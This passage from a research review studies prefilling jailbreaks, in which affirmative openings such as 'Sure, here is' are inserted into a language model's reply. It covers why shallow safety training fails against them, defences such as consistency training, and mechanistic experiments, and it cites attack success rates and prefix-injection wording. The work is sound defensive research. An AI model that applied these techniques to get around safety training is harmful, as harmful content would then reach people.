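*J-Anchor* (2026) sorts existing defences into those that train a model to recover from a harmful start, those that alter its token probabilities as it writes, and those that steer its internal state towards refusal. Training has produced some striking numbers. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained models to behave after a prefilled opening as they would have without it. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the bare request, and $q_t$ the probabilities of the model in training after it has read $t$ tokens of a $k$-token opening. The main part of the training objective is

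$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_t),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the original model would have started with "I", the new one learns to make "I" likely at every point in the opening, even in the middle of a sentence. A small additional term trains it on ordinary refusals.

They measured how much prefilling increases compliance by subtracting the share of requests a model answers without the opening from the share it answers with it. On 50 new pairs of requests and openings, this increase fell from 52 percentage points to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to 0 for Gemma-3-27B. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 59.4% to 58.6%. With only 50 pairs, the true increase could still be several percentage points, and MMLU does not measure needless refusals, which Coalson and Hong found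 after Qi and colleagues' retraining.

Gautam and colleagues also tried to make the model's internal state over the request the same whether or not the opening followed. This could not work, because a model of this kind processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its internal state over the request is already identical in both cases. A defence against prefilling has to change what happens after the opening begins.

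Reasoning models need the same treatment in their reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes adding a misleading start to the reasoning in half of the training examples. For harmful requests, the start leans towards compliance. For harmless ones, it comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusal, so the model must learn to override bad reasoning in both directions. Including harmless requests is a sensible way to address needless refusals, since training only on harmful ones would give the model no practice at recovering from excessive caution.

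A model that resists altered prompts can still comply when its answer is prefilled. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B only on ordinary jailbreak prompts, the extra compliance from prefilling fell from 52% to 34% on another set of requests. Coalson and Hong developed a method that trains a model to refuse through several separate internal routes. Across five models, it reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%, with three models at or below 5.5%. After this training, GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama-3-8B, and the six prompt-based attacks averaged 0.5%, but the same model answered 83.5% to 87.5% of requests when given 5 to 25 prefilled tokens of an affirmative opening.

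## Theory and measurements inside the model

Wei and colleagues argued that a model's old habits persist partly because of the InstructGPT training objective, which penalizes drift from the earlier model and includes a pretraining term. Both make it harder for the model to learn to refuse. They doubted that larger models or more data would fix this, and suggested that developers might have to build human values into pretraining.

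### What the drift penalty preserves

The pretraining term is hard to analyse, but the drift penalty has a simple mathematical effect. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ the earlier model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0)$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over replies drawn from $\pi$, and is zero only when the two models agree. As the first section noted, the best possible model reweights the old probabilities:

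$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero.

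In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as updating a prior belief, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also explain that developers need the penalty because, without it, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, and in practice the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

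$\pi_0$ is usually a model already trained on demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), so Wei and colleagues are slightly inaccurate in calling it the base model. If those demonstrations include refusals, $\pi_0$ already refuses some requests from the first word. But its training probably included very few replies that agree and then refuse, so once a reply has begun by agreeing, $\pi_0$ still continues it much as the pretrained model would.

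The same kind of formula holds partway through a reply. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a version for each token, with a measure of future reward in place of $r$. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every reply is either a refusal or an answer, and that refusals earn $\Delta$ more reward. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of refusing by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, wherever in the reply the model happens to be. With invented starting probabilities, the chance of refusing changes like this:

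| Point in the reply | Before training | Advantage of 5β | Advantage of 10β |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 94% | more than 99.9% |
| After an affirmative opening | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |

An advantage of 5β would make the model look safe in ordinary use, but after an affirmative opening it would still answer 87% of the time. Raising refusal after the opening to 94% as well would take another 4.7β. The penalty makes late refusal harder to teach, but not impossible. Korbak and colleagues also consider an absolute ban, which sets the probability of forbidden replies to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A model trained perfectly on such a ban would never answer a harmful request after agreeing to it, however rare late refusals had been before.

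### Openings the model never writes

Real training has a second problem, which the formula for the optimum doesn't capture. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model produces. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests immediately almost never writes an agreeable opening, so training hardly ever penalizes what it would write after one. Demonstrations don't solve this, since they rarely show a reply that starts to comply and then refuses.

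Once training has corrected the start of the reply, correcting the rest improves the rewritten objective very little. The shortfall from the best possible score is $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, an average over the model's own replies. In the example with an advantage of 10β, if the model now agrees to a harmful request once in 10,000 replies and still refuses only 0.1% of the time after agreeing, when the optimum is 96%, the shortfall is about 0.0003β per reply. If it still refused only 10% of the time at the start, the shortfall would be about 6.7β, some 20,000 times as large.

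A larger reward for refusing can outweigh the drift penalty, but it does little good if the model never reaches the affirmative openings after which it could earn that reward. In that case, developers have to put the openings into training themselves, as Qi and colleagues did in their retraining.

### Where the trained and base models differ

The expected result is shallow safety alignment, in which training changes the first few tokens just enough to start a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested for it with the harmful answers they had used for prefilling. At each position $k$ in an answer $y$, they gave the base model and the safety-trained model the request and the tokens before that position, then measured

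$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. After several words of a harmful answer, the trained model's predictions were close to those of a model that had never learned to refuse.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 later. The later divergence is still not negligible. Because the two models differ in all their instruction training, not just in safety training, the measurement shows where training changed the model's predictions but not whether those changes concern refusal.

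Bach and colleagues tried amplifying the differences between the trained model and its base model. At each step, they found the tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did, and made them less likely in proportion to the gap. With four tokens prefilled, this cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method could only work if the two models still differed after the opening, so safety training may leave a tendency to refuse later in the reply that is too weak to produce a refusal by itself. However, the intervention changed the model's predictions drastically, raising the divergence to between 6 and 10. Scores on most knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure needless refusals.

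Undoing a model's safety training also changes its predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the change at each token. After six updates, the model answered 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%, and its predictions had changed much more at the start of replies than later. This fits the idea that the model's safety depended mostly on those first tokens.

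Some newer training methods produce a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful requests but low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding how to respond. Its divergence from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. So shallowness results from particular training methods and is not inherent in language models. However, a high divergence late in a reply doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse there, since a change of style would also raise it.

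### Predictable text gives a weak training signal

Qi and colleagues' argument about unseen openings explains why training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun to comply. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues add a reason why even the later tokens of an ordinary refusal may teach the model little. They use "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. After "I cannot help with", a base model can already predict much of the refusal, so it has little left to learn from those tokens.

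Training on demonstrations of refusals changes the model most at the start of the response, where refusals and answers diverge. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient with respect to that token's score has magnitude $1 - p$. At the first word of a refusal, $p$ might be 0.05, so the magnitude is 0.95. If $p$ is 0.99 by the twentieth word, the magnitude is only 0.01.

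Lyu and colleagues state this as a theorem. They assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token in both the refusals and the harmful answers a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for a very small $\epsilon$. They then prove that these later tokens contribute little to training, and that the model's predictions there stay close to the base model's. The theorem covers training on demonstrations and direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where Qi and colleagues' argument is more relevant. The theorem also requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of updates grows, which limits how much training can change the model in total.

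The near-certainty assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the actual next tokens. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They describe this as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. Because there are many ways to say the same thing, 0.5 is high for one exact token, and a model could be nearly certain to go on refusing even if no particular wording is nearly certain.

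But the proof depends on the probability of each token. At a probability of 0.5, the push on the correct token is half its maximum, which is not negligible. The theorem bounds how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its internal scores by $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ this bound is 1, which the sensitivity can never exceed anyway, so the theorem adds no constraint. An average of 0.5 probably mixes near-certain tokens, such as the second half of a word, with real choices, and those choices would still provide a training signal. Lyu and colleagues plausibly explain why training concentrates on early tokens, but their theorem does not establish this explanation for real models.

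Another explanation, from Bach and colleagues, is that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction, while signals from later tokens weaken as they pass through a longer context. This isn't obviously right, since a transformer uses the same parameters and the same number of layers at every position. Lyu and colleagues at least specify that the model should learn little from later tokens that are predictable.

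If a text's direction matters more than its depth, an attack should also work in the middle of a reply. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off refusals at random points and adding the beginning of a harmful answer. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat further trained on ordinary refusals, adding 25 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 76.6% of the time in the middle of a refusal and 75.3% at the start of a reply, so the preceding refusal text gave almost no protection. Retraining in the style of Qi and colleagues lowered the success rate to 3.8% at the start but only to 18.4% in the middle.

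These results suggest that the most recent words affect what the model writes next more than the overall direction of the reply does. Otherwise, a long refusal should have prevented a short harmful insertion from working. The percentages are probably too high, because Lyu and colleagues counted any continuation as a successful attack, even a useless one, if its first 50 tokens contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases.

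### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

An affirmative opening may work by making the model stop representing the request as harmful. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), Kwon tested this idea by examining the internals of several small open models. The main experiments used the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused all 100 harmful requests when asked directly. When Kwon prefilled its answers with "Sure, here is", it refused only 3.

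Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored 0.975 on average, while harmless requests scored 0.055. The model's internal state therefore represented the harmful requests as harmful before the model answered them.

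As Kwon acknowledges, the opening could not have changed this score, because the score depends only on the prompt. The high score still shows that the model's compliance wasn't due to a failure to recognize harm. The probe also generalizes less well than it appears to, averaging only 0.49 on harmful requests from another collection with different wording.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used this information, Kwon added the probe's "harmful" direction back into the model's state while it processed the opening and wrote the next 18 tokens. Adding it during only the first half of this span raised refusals to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it during only the second half raised them to just 6%, even at double strength. In a similar test, random directions of the same size restored refusal 14% of the time on average, so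 part of the effect came from disturbing the model. Still, the results suggest that the signal can affect refusal if it is strong enough early in the reply.

### Blocking the opening's influence

Kwon's most useful test of Wei and colleagues' explanation manipulates attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. For the first few steps after the opening, Kwon stopped the model from attending directly to the opening's tokens. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from prompt tokens instead. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic rule classed as harmful.

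| Model | Nothing blocked | Opening blocked | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking attention to the opening made about as much difference in the base models, which have no safety training, as in the chat model. This suggests that the opening works through ordinary text continuation, in which the model keeps attending to "Sure, here is" and writes what usually follows. If the opening worked by switching off something that safety training had installed, blocking it should have made little difference in the base models. Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect, so the opening seems to matter most while the model is starting its answer.

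Safety training did affect what happened after Kwon blocked the opening. The chat model's refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control, whereas the base model's text deteriorated. The block made continuing the answer less likely, and 24% of the lost probability went to words that begin a refusal in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. These results, like those of Bach and colleagues' intervention, suggest that a weak tendency to refuse remains after the opening.

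The control matches the amount of attention removed but not the position of the blocked tokens. Blocking the words immediately before the continuation may be more disruptive than blocking words further back, whatever those words say. Blocking a neutral opening of the same length would help to separate the effect of the opening's position from the effect of its wording. The block also can't affect the first new token, because the model computes that token from its state at the last word of the opening.

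In another test, Kwon prefilled "Sure, here is a poem about" after harmful requests. The model almost never refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions. These replies resemble the unfaithful ones that Zhu and colleagues found, and suggest that the opening's content matters as well as its friendly tone.

One independent researcher, Kwon, did all this work, mostly on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases, but a closer reading of 48 replies counted as non-refusals found that 45 were harmful, so the method probably didn't distort the main result much. Model size may matter more, since the larger Qwen2.5-7B chat model still refused 24% of requests after the opening, and blocking attention to the opening didn't make it refuse more often, although it did reduce harmful content.

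Kwon's experiments also leave the prompt unchanged, whereas prefix injection adds an instruction to it. The model has already processed an instruction such as "begin with 'Absolutely! Here's'" by the end of the prompt, where Kwon applies the probe. The instruction could weaken the model's internal signal of harm, or affect refusal in some other way before the reply begins. Kwon notes that some other attacks that alter the prompt do weaken or shift this signal. The results are therefore evidence only about the second step of Wei and colleagues' explanation, and do not show why a model follows the instruction to write the opening.
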